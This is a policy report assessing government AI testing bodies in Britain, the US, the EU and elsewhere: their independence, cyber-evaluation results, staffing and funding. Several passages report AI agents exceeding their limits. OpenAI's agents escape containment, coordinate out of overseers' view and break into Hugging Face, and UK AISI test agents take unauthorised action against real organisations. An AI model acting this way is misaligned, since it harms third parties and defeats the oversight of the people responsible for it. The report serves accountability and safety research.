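The institute has no more legal protection than the American centre, since ministers could stop its reports or replace its leaders without asking Parliament to change the law. So far it has published findings that embarrass AI companies. A harder test would be whether it published a finding that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious fault in a model the government had just agreed to use. Outsiders would struggle to tell if the institute withheld such a finding.

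### The AI Office: a regulator with political superiors

The AI Office does not control all of its own decisions because it is part of the Commission, whose members are politicians. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. This protects the Office from pressure by those governments, but the Commission's own priorities can still influence its decisions.

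Some of those priorities conflict with strict enforcement. The Commission wants European companies to adopt AI faster, and many of them use American models that the Office might restrict. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could also cause a dispute with the US government. The Commission might therefore delay or soften a case for reasons unrelated to the technical evidence.

Having these aims in one institution isn't always harmful. Officials who know how businesses use a model may choose a remedy that reduces the danger without cutting off every customer. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the Commission weakened a measure because the evidence was poor or because enforcement was inconvenient.

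The Scientific Panel is only a partial safeguard. Its experts are independent, but the Office decides whether to act on their warnings. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but a decision not to investigate is much harder for anyone to challenge.

The Office's long vacancies in its top scientific post and at the head of its safety unit look more like slow recruitment than political interference. The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will give more evidence of whether politics is interfering. A delay until January would mean little, but if the Commission dropped the cases, its explanation would show whether it did so because of the facts, the disputed scope of the Act or something else.

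### What legal independence would add

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, is independent by law. Parliament set it up in legislation that requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year and gives it "complete discretion" over how it does so. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. The law did not prevent this, but it helped make the omission obvious, and the government was heavily criticised for it.

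Similar rules would have made the most difference to the American centre's publications. If a law had required it to publish a summary of each assessment, with exceptions for classified details, officials could not have told it to stop publishing without claiming an exception, which Congress could then have questioned.

Legal protection would do less for the centre's leaders. A fixed term might make it more awkward to remove a director after four days, but American presidents have broad constitutional power to dismiss executive officials. A bill in Congress would write the centre into law, making it harder to abolish, but this would not necessarily protect its director.

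Independence would not make officials follow the centre's advice either, and it could leave the centre further from the people making decisions. Lutnick could still have imposed and lifted the controls on Mythos and Fable. If officials had to consult the centre and give written reasons for rejecting its findings, elected leaders and their appointees would still make the decision, but others could see whether they had considered the evidence.

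## Judging the bodies by what they found and missed

A testing body gets results if it learns something about a model that the developer did not know, early enough for someone to act, and someone then acts. The number of models tested is a poor measure of this. According to Parallel Parliament, a British minister said in October 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested over 30 models, and the institute's parent department gave much the same figure the following July. The figure is too rough to show how fast the institute works, and it does not show whether the tests mattered.

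The public record is also incomplete. UK AISI says its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and research aims, so outsiders will miss some of its successes and probably some of its failures.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its findings six days later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

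The institute also ran the model through The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is only weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

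Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Anthropic probably learned little from UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, since it was already withholding the model because of its hacking ability. The evaluation was more useful to everyone else, because a company that calls its own model dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and UK AISI had nothing to sell. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. UK AISI's results supported Anthropic's claim of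 a large advance, but only for poorly defended targets.

The results were soon out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones, because an increase from three to six successes could easily be luck. Cooling Tower had not been completed before, so its completion is a clearer sign of progress.

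The institute also had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend.

The April findings mainly gave defenders a warning while the public still could not use the model. UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. Its study of open-weight models found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If the newer gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded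 a model of similar ability by some time between August and November 2026. There is no public evidence of how many organisations used the time before then to improve their security.

### Red-team findings and repairs

The institute's attacks on safeguards are better evidence that it finds things developers have missed, because a developer that knew of a serious gap would normally try to close it before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

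Safeguards can improve a good deal from one model to the next. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checks Astra against tricks that worked in earlier rounds of testing, so one finding can protect later models. But the company uses several sources of testing, including its own staff, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from UK AISI.

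A red team can also still find many failures in a model with a refusal rate of 91.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse, but the calculation helps explain how the institute can keep finding gaps in every leading model while developers keep repairing them.

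Some findings came in time but did not stop a release, as with Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government restricted that model only after Amazon took a similar concern to the Treasury Secretary. Amazon may or may not have found the same weakness, but its warning reached someone who could get the government to act.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute designed the network with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and that it belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

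GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under the same conditions is above about 78%. Those conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start. The result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

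OpenAI already suspected that Astra was this capable, and said before releasing it that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but had no success against fully hardened targets.

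UK AISI therefore added evidence that Astra models could defeat a network that government security experts had helped to protect, but it did not discover the danger. It could quickly get that evidence to the people who needed it. Constantin reports that the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. A private tester can publish the same warning but does not have a national security agency to repeat it.

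The result also limited what the institute can measure with this network. Its staff had expected it to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Two models now solve it every time, so the institute can't use their success rates to tell which is better at hacking. It can still compare their speed and cost, but it will need a harder network to measure the next advance.

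### The US centre's results

The US centre's clearest public results concern Chinese models. According to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2. The usual test needs adjusting because the centre is not helping the Chinese developers repair their models. These evaluations succeed if Americans learn about a weakness before they adopt the model.

The centre can reach some of those users through the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies. It has agreed to support evaluations for the administration when the government is choosing AI products. If the government rejected or restricted a model because of the centre's tests, that would be good evidence that the tests matter, and the centre would not need any power over the developer.

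UK AISI assessed the same two Chinese models, which is useful if each body can check the other's results. But Raconteur reports that the two bodies' methods are not standardised, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences. If the bodies reached different conclusions about GLM-5.2, it would be hard to tell whether one had made a mistake or they had measured different things. Repeating British work also leaves a centre with about 30 staff less time for other work.

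The chemistry benchmark that the centre built with Scale AI showed that models usually answered questions they had themselves identified as potentially dangerous. Developers can use this finding because it points to a specific fault in models' refusal behaviour. It is too early to know whether developers will correct it.

### Missing credits in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it built and tested a model. In July 2026 Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. Transformer suggested that UK AISI had been better at finding them.

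Two documents are a small sample, and the companies wrote both. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how far outsiders could verify what Anthropic reported, a reasonable question for any system card. The credits to UK AISI are still fairly convincing, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. A missing credit is weaker evidence, since the company may have left it out for many reasons.

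The difference in size might account for some of the gap. Suppose the two cards credited UK AISI with six findings. A body with a third of its staff, working in the same way, would have two on average, but would have none about 14% of the time. The centre may also have worked differently. Measuring how well a model can hack produces a score, while attacking its safeguards produces a list of weaknesses that a developer can put in a system card.

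The centre's test results may have come too late to include in Anthropic's card. Anthropic released the models on 9 June, and the centre's staff seem to have tested them only days before Anthropic took them offline that month.

Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for the omissions in OpenAI's card than for those in Anthropic's. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the US has had a classified process for measuring AI models since June. Officials stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in the same month. OpenAI could not have printed a classified finding. Anthropic must have written most of its card before these changes, so they are unlikely to explain its missing credits.

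The system cards are therefore good evidence that UK AISI found real weaknesses, but poor evidence that the US centre found none. The centre could largely settle whether it found any by publishing how many vulnerabilities it reported to each developer and how many the developer fixed, without describing any of them.

### What nobody in government caught

When OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards off. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a detailed timeline:

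| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a software server that they had already taken over | OpenAI took the server offline, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
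| 8 July | Reached the public internet by a new route | Nobody at OpenAI at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI, which then linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Hugging Face was the first to find the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack and that it had used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. It did not say whose system was responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), the company later found through analysis that an agent had been in its systems for about two and a half days before the main attack, which involved more than 17,600 actions.

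OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later it found stolen Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored, and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. By then OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the server failure in early July, an internal investigation found that agents had compromised the server. OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In particular, incident managers did not understand that the agents were exchanging messages and sharing their findings.

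More staff at UK AISI or the US centre would probably not have helped. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an agreement to test models before release would not have covered it. Testing the prototype by itself might not have revealed the problem either, because much of the danger came from agents working together. A government body would have needed access to OpenAI's internal monitoring and someone who could recognise the problem when OpenAI's own staff had not.

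The second model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sold a version of it. Some of the agents using it also ran code on Hugging Face's systems or took data from them, which strengthens the AI Office's case under the AI Act.

### When governments learned of it

No public account seems to establish when any government first learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The latest possible date is 21 July, when OpenAI announced it. Governments could have read about the attack itself five days earlier in Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's description of its initial response names Hugging Face, the software company JFrog, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but no government agency. OpenAI may still have told officials privately.

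In a letter published by the UK Parliament in September, a committee chair asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Office could not fine a company for breaking this rule until 2 August.

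UK AISI soon had an incident of its own. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had run one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published an account a week later.

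The institute had given the agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters only a week after OpenAI announced what its own agents had done. It handled the discovery better than OpenAI, but it did not prevent the same kind of failure. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

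### Limits that money does not remove

On 29 November 2026 UK AISI's two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

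The directors were writing about ways of keeping AI systems safe, which is a different problem from testing them. Finding a weak safeguard in time achieves much less if nobody knows how to build a strong one. The institute funds research on these techniques and might gain from the warning, but the letter also gives readers less reason to feel reassured when a model passes a test.

A government body may be unable to do a job because it lacks resources or because nobody knows how to do it. If a better-funded organisation already does the job, the government body could probably do it with more money. If even the developers can't do it, more money could fund research but wouldn't guarantee an answer.

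| Problem | Main cause | Would more money solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre can assess only a few models in depth | Too few staff | Mostly |
| UK AISI's test agents reached real organisations | Weak isolation and monitoring of tests | Mostly |
| No government body spotted OpenAI's escaped agents | No view of the company's internal systems | No, it would need access |
| Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time they tried it | Models improving faster than the tests | Partly, by paying for harder tests |
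| Nobody can test reliably for hidden backdoors | Missing science | Only if research succeeds |
| Models may behave differently when they recognise a test | Missing science | Only if research succeeds |

OpenAI had far more money than any government tester and full access to its own systems, but it still let the hacking tests continue after an alert in June. This was partly due to a gap in knowledge, because nobody had expected agents to organise themselves in this way. But staff also misjudged evidence they already had, and better procedures could have helped without any scientific advance.

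Outside groups face the same scientific limits. METR and Redwood Research could examine how OpenAI's agents had behaved, but only after the attack and with OpenAI's agreement. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but another tester, or Irregular with more time, might have found a way. UK AISI is trying to improve evaluation methods, and in October it published technical guidance on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

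The November letter did reach someone who could act on it. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on principles for controlling AI, including independent checks on its development. Britain will not host the G20 leaders' summit until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the institute estimated in February, it would be about six times as long by then as it is now.

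## Smaller national institutes and their network

The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries that have formed institutes like the British one, and South Korea has one too. These institutes often resemble the British one only in name. Some write guidance for companies, others fund professors, and a few mainly help existing laboratories work together.

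### What the eight institutes are for

| Country | Host | Mandate | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, a government technology agency | Study and promote methods and standards for evaluating AI safety | Guidance and standards |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state electronics research institute | Lead on safety policy, run experiments and research new risks | Guidance and research, with some testing |
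| Canada | The federal innovation department | Advance the science of AI safety so that governments can act on the risks | Funding research |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Develop ways to test AI, especially finished applications | Guidance and standards |
| France | The national security secretariat and the economy ministry | Bring together the state's existing AI evaluators and security specialists | Coordination |
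| India | The government's IndiaAI Mission | Support safety research at universities and other partners | Coordination |
| China | An association of universities and laboratories | Link Chinese safety researchers and represent them abroad | Coordination |
| Australia | The federal industry department | Assess new AI capabilities and advise the government on risks | Testing and advice |

A headcount would be a poor measure of the bodies in France, India and China, because other organisations employ most of the people who would do the work. Official documents and press reports give a better idea of the size of those in Japan, South Korea and Canada.

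### Japan: more money than people to spend it

Japan has published the most about its institute, and much of it is unflattering. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also had jobs at other organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

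The plan says the safety institute lacks the staff, money and computing power to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. It relies on work by national laboratories and contractors. For example, the National Institute of Informatics created a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and the safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The safety institute doesn't look for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions either. As a result, it has mostly produced guides for companies.

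Money is no longer the main obstacle. The institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, and the government set aside ¥8.8 billion in the next one to strengthen it. At the plan's exchange rate of 150 yen to the dollar, that is an increase from about $2.5 million to $59 million, which is nearly six times the US centre's regular yearly budget. But supplementary budgets are one-off, and in April the Cabinet Office was still looking for a stable source of funding.

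The sum is about $1.9 million for each of the 31 staff, far more than their salaries would require. Some of it will go to the national laboratory AIST for research on robot safety. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省), describes a project that will pay companies to do much of the technical work. The project's targets include one guide and one testing tool for AI agents, three datasets and one evaluation program. These would help Japanese businesses but wouldn't give the government a team able to test a new frontier model.

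In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, ordered ministers to aim for 200 staff at the country's AI safety institute, about the size of the British institute. The April roadmap sets lower targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. To help reach 60, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Only three would work on AI security and national security, while five would mostly write guidelines and study data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and robotics.

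The Japan AI Safety Institute has some of the same hiring problems as the AI Office. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) attributes them to a shortage of specialists and limits on civil servants' pay. The report also describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose staff work under different information policies and several layers of management. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technology bodies take part (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), so even a small change of direction may require wide agreement.

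Japan's institute is not a regulator and can't fine a company or approve a model, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The government may soon gain more power over developers. On 18 November 2026 a government working group proposed legal duties for providers of powerful AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism. Providers, including foreign companies, would have to take safety measures and report to the government, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). They would be penalised only if they failed to report or disobeyed an order.

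Someone would have to judge those reports, and the institute is the obvious candidate because the April plan already assigns it to give technical support to investigations under Japan's existing AI law. Japan could then be in much the same position as the EU, with the power to demand information but few specialists to assess it.

### South Korea: six evaluators

The Korean institute is smaller still. An article in the newspaper Edaily (이데일리), *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'*, reported in September 2026 that only six of the institute's staff did technical evaluations. The institute also had much less money and computing power than its British, American and Japanese counterparts.

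The headline compares those six people with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure must include policy and support staff, which makes the gap look twice as large as it is. UK AISI has roughly 100 technical staff, about 17 times the Korean number.

The Korea AI Safety Institute began in November 2024 with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Its director said then that it was not a regulatory agency and would help Korean companies expand abroad. The institute is also responsible for leading on safety policy, according to its *AISI Career* page, so some of its staff presumably do work other than testing.

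The Korea AI Safety Institute has few evaluators, but they are working on relevant problems. In January 2026 the institute hosted a four-day meeting with American officials and scientists on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It presented work on testing AI agents in closed environments and on automatically generating prompts about CBRN weapons (Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026). Participants also visited South Korea's defence research agency, which has experts the institute could not afford to hire.

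Six people can't do this for many models. If they spent a third of their time testing particular models, as in the earlier staffing example, they would have 88 staff-weeks a year, while a published evaluation by the US centre appears to take at least 92 staff-weeks.

### Canada: a budget mostly for research

Canada's institute is abbreviated CAISI, as the US centre was until September 2026. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* lists its budget as C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. At IFP's American rate of US$350,000 per employee, that would pay for about 20 people. Canadian salaries are lower, but some of the money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's own staff.

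Canada announced its AI safety institute and a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, on the same day (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). In July 2025, it joined UK AISI in launching the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

It was unclear from the start whether Canada meant to test frontier models. At the institute's launch, a senior official told The Logic that the mandate included testing, but that the government hadn't decided which risks to check for or whether to examine models before release. By July 2026, the OECD's summary, *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), described the institute as set up to evaluate advanced models for safety risks. This describes its purpose but is not evidence that it has tested an unreleased model.

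### Could any of them test a frontier model alone?

A full frontier evaluation needs early access to the model, specialists in several kinds of danger, and computing power. Computing power may be the easiest of these to get, since a hacking campaign on one model costs roughly $7,700, which any of these countries could afford.

Japan clearly can't yet test a model for the full range of dangers. South Korea could probably test for one or two, but not all of them. Canada could pay for the test runs but would need researchers from outside its institute for much of the other work. France may have enough people for a serious cyber evaluation if its national cybersecurity agency and its computer science institute, Inria, make them available. Singapore is good at testing finished applications, such as a hospital's chatbot, but that is different from testing whether a new model can help someone make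 a weapon. Australia only opened its institute in 2026, and India's depends on its academic partners.

China is the most likely exception. Its laboratories have large research teams and ample computing power, and its companies make the best open-weight models. A Chinese body could therefore test leading Chinese models without outside help, but it would have little chance of early access to American ones.

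The other seven have much the same problem with American models. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, according to The New York Times. Japan signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but the main items its Cabinet Office lists are sharing information on evaluation, developing tools and exchanging views on the technology, with no mention of early access. Japan's governing party wants developers to ask the institute to test models before release, and the April plan includes evaluating new products from companies that have signed such memorandums.

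### The network and what it shares

Six of the eight countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The other members are Kenya, the EU, Britain and the United States. India and China are not members, although the network met in India in February 2026.

The United States initiated the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. The British government's notice, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a new focus on the science of measurement.

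Software is the easiest resource to share. National institutes that use Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, don't have to write their own and can more easily rerun each other's tests. UK AISI has also released an "Engineering Playbook", which it demonstrated to the other network members. Japan open-sourced its own evaluation tool and the test data in September 2025. The tool is meant for companies checking their AI products, so it complements Inspect more than it competes with it.

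The network also writes guidance on testing. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. One point of agreement was the basic principle that an evaluation should have a clear purpose.

The guidance that members completed around the time of their 2026 meeting in Seoul is more practical. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a benchmark, how to draw out a model's full abilities, which records to keep and how to make results comparable, including the settings for running a model. If the British and American bodies both followed it, developers would have less reason to complain about differences between their methods.

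France's contribution, aimed at institutes with little money, advises them to identify first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then to start with a cheap test and go further only if it finds something. This is sensible for a team of six, though a cheap test could miss a danger that appears only after a long run.

Staff from different institutes mostly meet at workshops. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images as well as text. Participants can learn about a method in two days, but they can't carry out an evaluation together in that time.

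### A joint test in ten languages

No member could easily have carried out the network's second joint exercise alone. Singapore led it, and the members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. A language model graded the answers, and people also reviewed them.

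The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and between types of harm. The automatic grader's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on it might have reported a model as safe because the grader misread the answers. The exercise also showed that a prompt has to make sense in the local culture to be a fair test, which literal translation doesn't ensure.

A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on hacking. The exercise was mainly meant to teach the participants how to run such tests, so it produced more lessons about method than conclusions about particular models. The network released its reports on both exercises in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute.

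Neither exercise was a pre-deployment test. The language exercise used open-weight models, which members could share without a developer's permission. That made cooperation much easier than it would be with an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Does pooling work?

Pooling works well for tools, methods and tests of public models. Ten institutes don't each need to write their own evaluation software, and a Kenyan team will usually be better than a British one at judging an answer in Kiswahili. Some repetition is useful because a second institute may catch the first one's mistake. But South Korea gains little by using its six evaluators to repeat a British hacking test when they could test how models respond to dangerous requests in Korean.

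Relying on other institutes' results works much less well for unreleased models. A developer usually makes its access agreement with one government, and joining the network doesn't give the other members a right to use the model. The White House's September 2026 request to withhold new models from UK AISI shows that even this access is fragile. Any smaller institutes relying on British results would also have lost their source of early warnings.

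Secrecy limits what members can learn from each other's tests. UK AISI shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but it would still withhold details of successful attacks on safeguards and test data on weapons and hacking. There are good reasons to withhold this information, but other institutes then have to trust results they can't check.

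Pooling staff also adds few evaluators. Even if all 31 people at Japan's institute were evaluators, they and South Korea's six would total 37, little more than a third of UK AISI's technical staff. Most members therefore depend on Britain for software, expertise and coordination. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped set up the other institutes.

IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests joint funding, which could pay for a secretariat and help members with few resources take part. A secretariat would make the network less dependent on whichever country coordinates it. It would not improve access to models unless developers also agreed to let several governments use the same model, or at least see the full results.

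## Choosing how to close a gap

When a body has more tasks than it can manage, the government can pay for more staff, charge developers, give some of the work to others or drop some tasks. The best choice depends on what the body lacks, since hiring more engineers would not give it the right to access a model.

### More money for the US centre

The main American proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year for the centre for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is double the centre's 2026 appropriation but $7 million less than the Trump administration requested for 2027. IFP's method gives a cost of about $454,000 per post, so $20 million would pay for 44 people, compared with about 30 now.

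The $20 million comes from a budget rule, not an estimate of what the centre needs. Transformer reports that a bill could not exceed a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also wanted a higher figure but not one that would "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

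The House Science Committee record shows that members adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and monitoring of AI systems that do AI research. If the bill passed in this form, the centre would have more money but also more tasks.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, about $290,000. That is nearly 50% more than the top of the centre's advertised range. Paying all 15 the maximum instead of the top of that range would add only about $1.4 million a year, so the limit of 15 is hard to justify by cost. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too.

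### What a legal basis would change

The influence the bill would give the centre may matter more than the money. White House officials would have to include the centre's director in any interagency process they convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre had neither right when officials decided what to do about Mythos and Fable.

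The director could also publish evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had supplied. The bill does not require publication, so a director under political pressure could keep results private. It also gives the centre no regulatory power, and the law would expire after five years.

Another clause would stop any American government body from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the centre. This would make companies more willing to show the centre embarrassing failures. But if lawyers interpreted "information" to include test results, officials might be unable to act on a serious finding.

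The more ambitious Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would give the centre $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That averages $100 million a year, more than the $84 million a year that IFP estimates for the full list of existing tasks. But some of the money would have to pay for new work. According to Obernolte's office, the centre would license private auditors and receive reports of serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger.

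Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. Democrats objected to that provision, while some Republicans argued that regulation would undermine innovation. Transformer wrote in July that the dispute over state laws had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

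### Moving the centre out of NIST

The same draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in other departments. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, while the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

Moving the centre would cost little compared with increasing its budget, but it would disrupt a team of about 30 that has no permanent director. It would also separate the centre from NIST's standards specialists and place it in a department with its own priorities. The AI Security and Innovation Act goes no further than allowing the Commerce Secretary to study a transfer within the department.

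### Money from existing budgets and donors

The administration can give the centre more money without a new law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over how to spend about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion research account. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that money. The increase would come at the expense of other NIST laboratories, which may already face cuts. The House's 2027 spending bill provides $725 million for NIST research, excluding community projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

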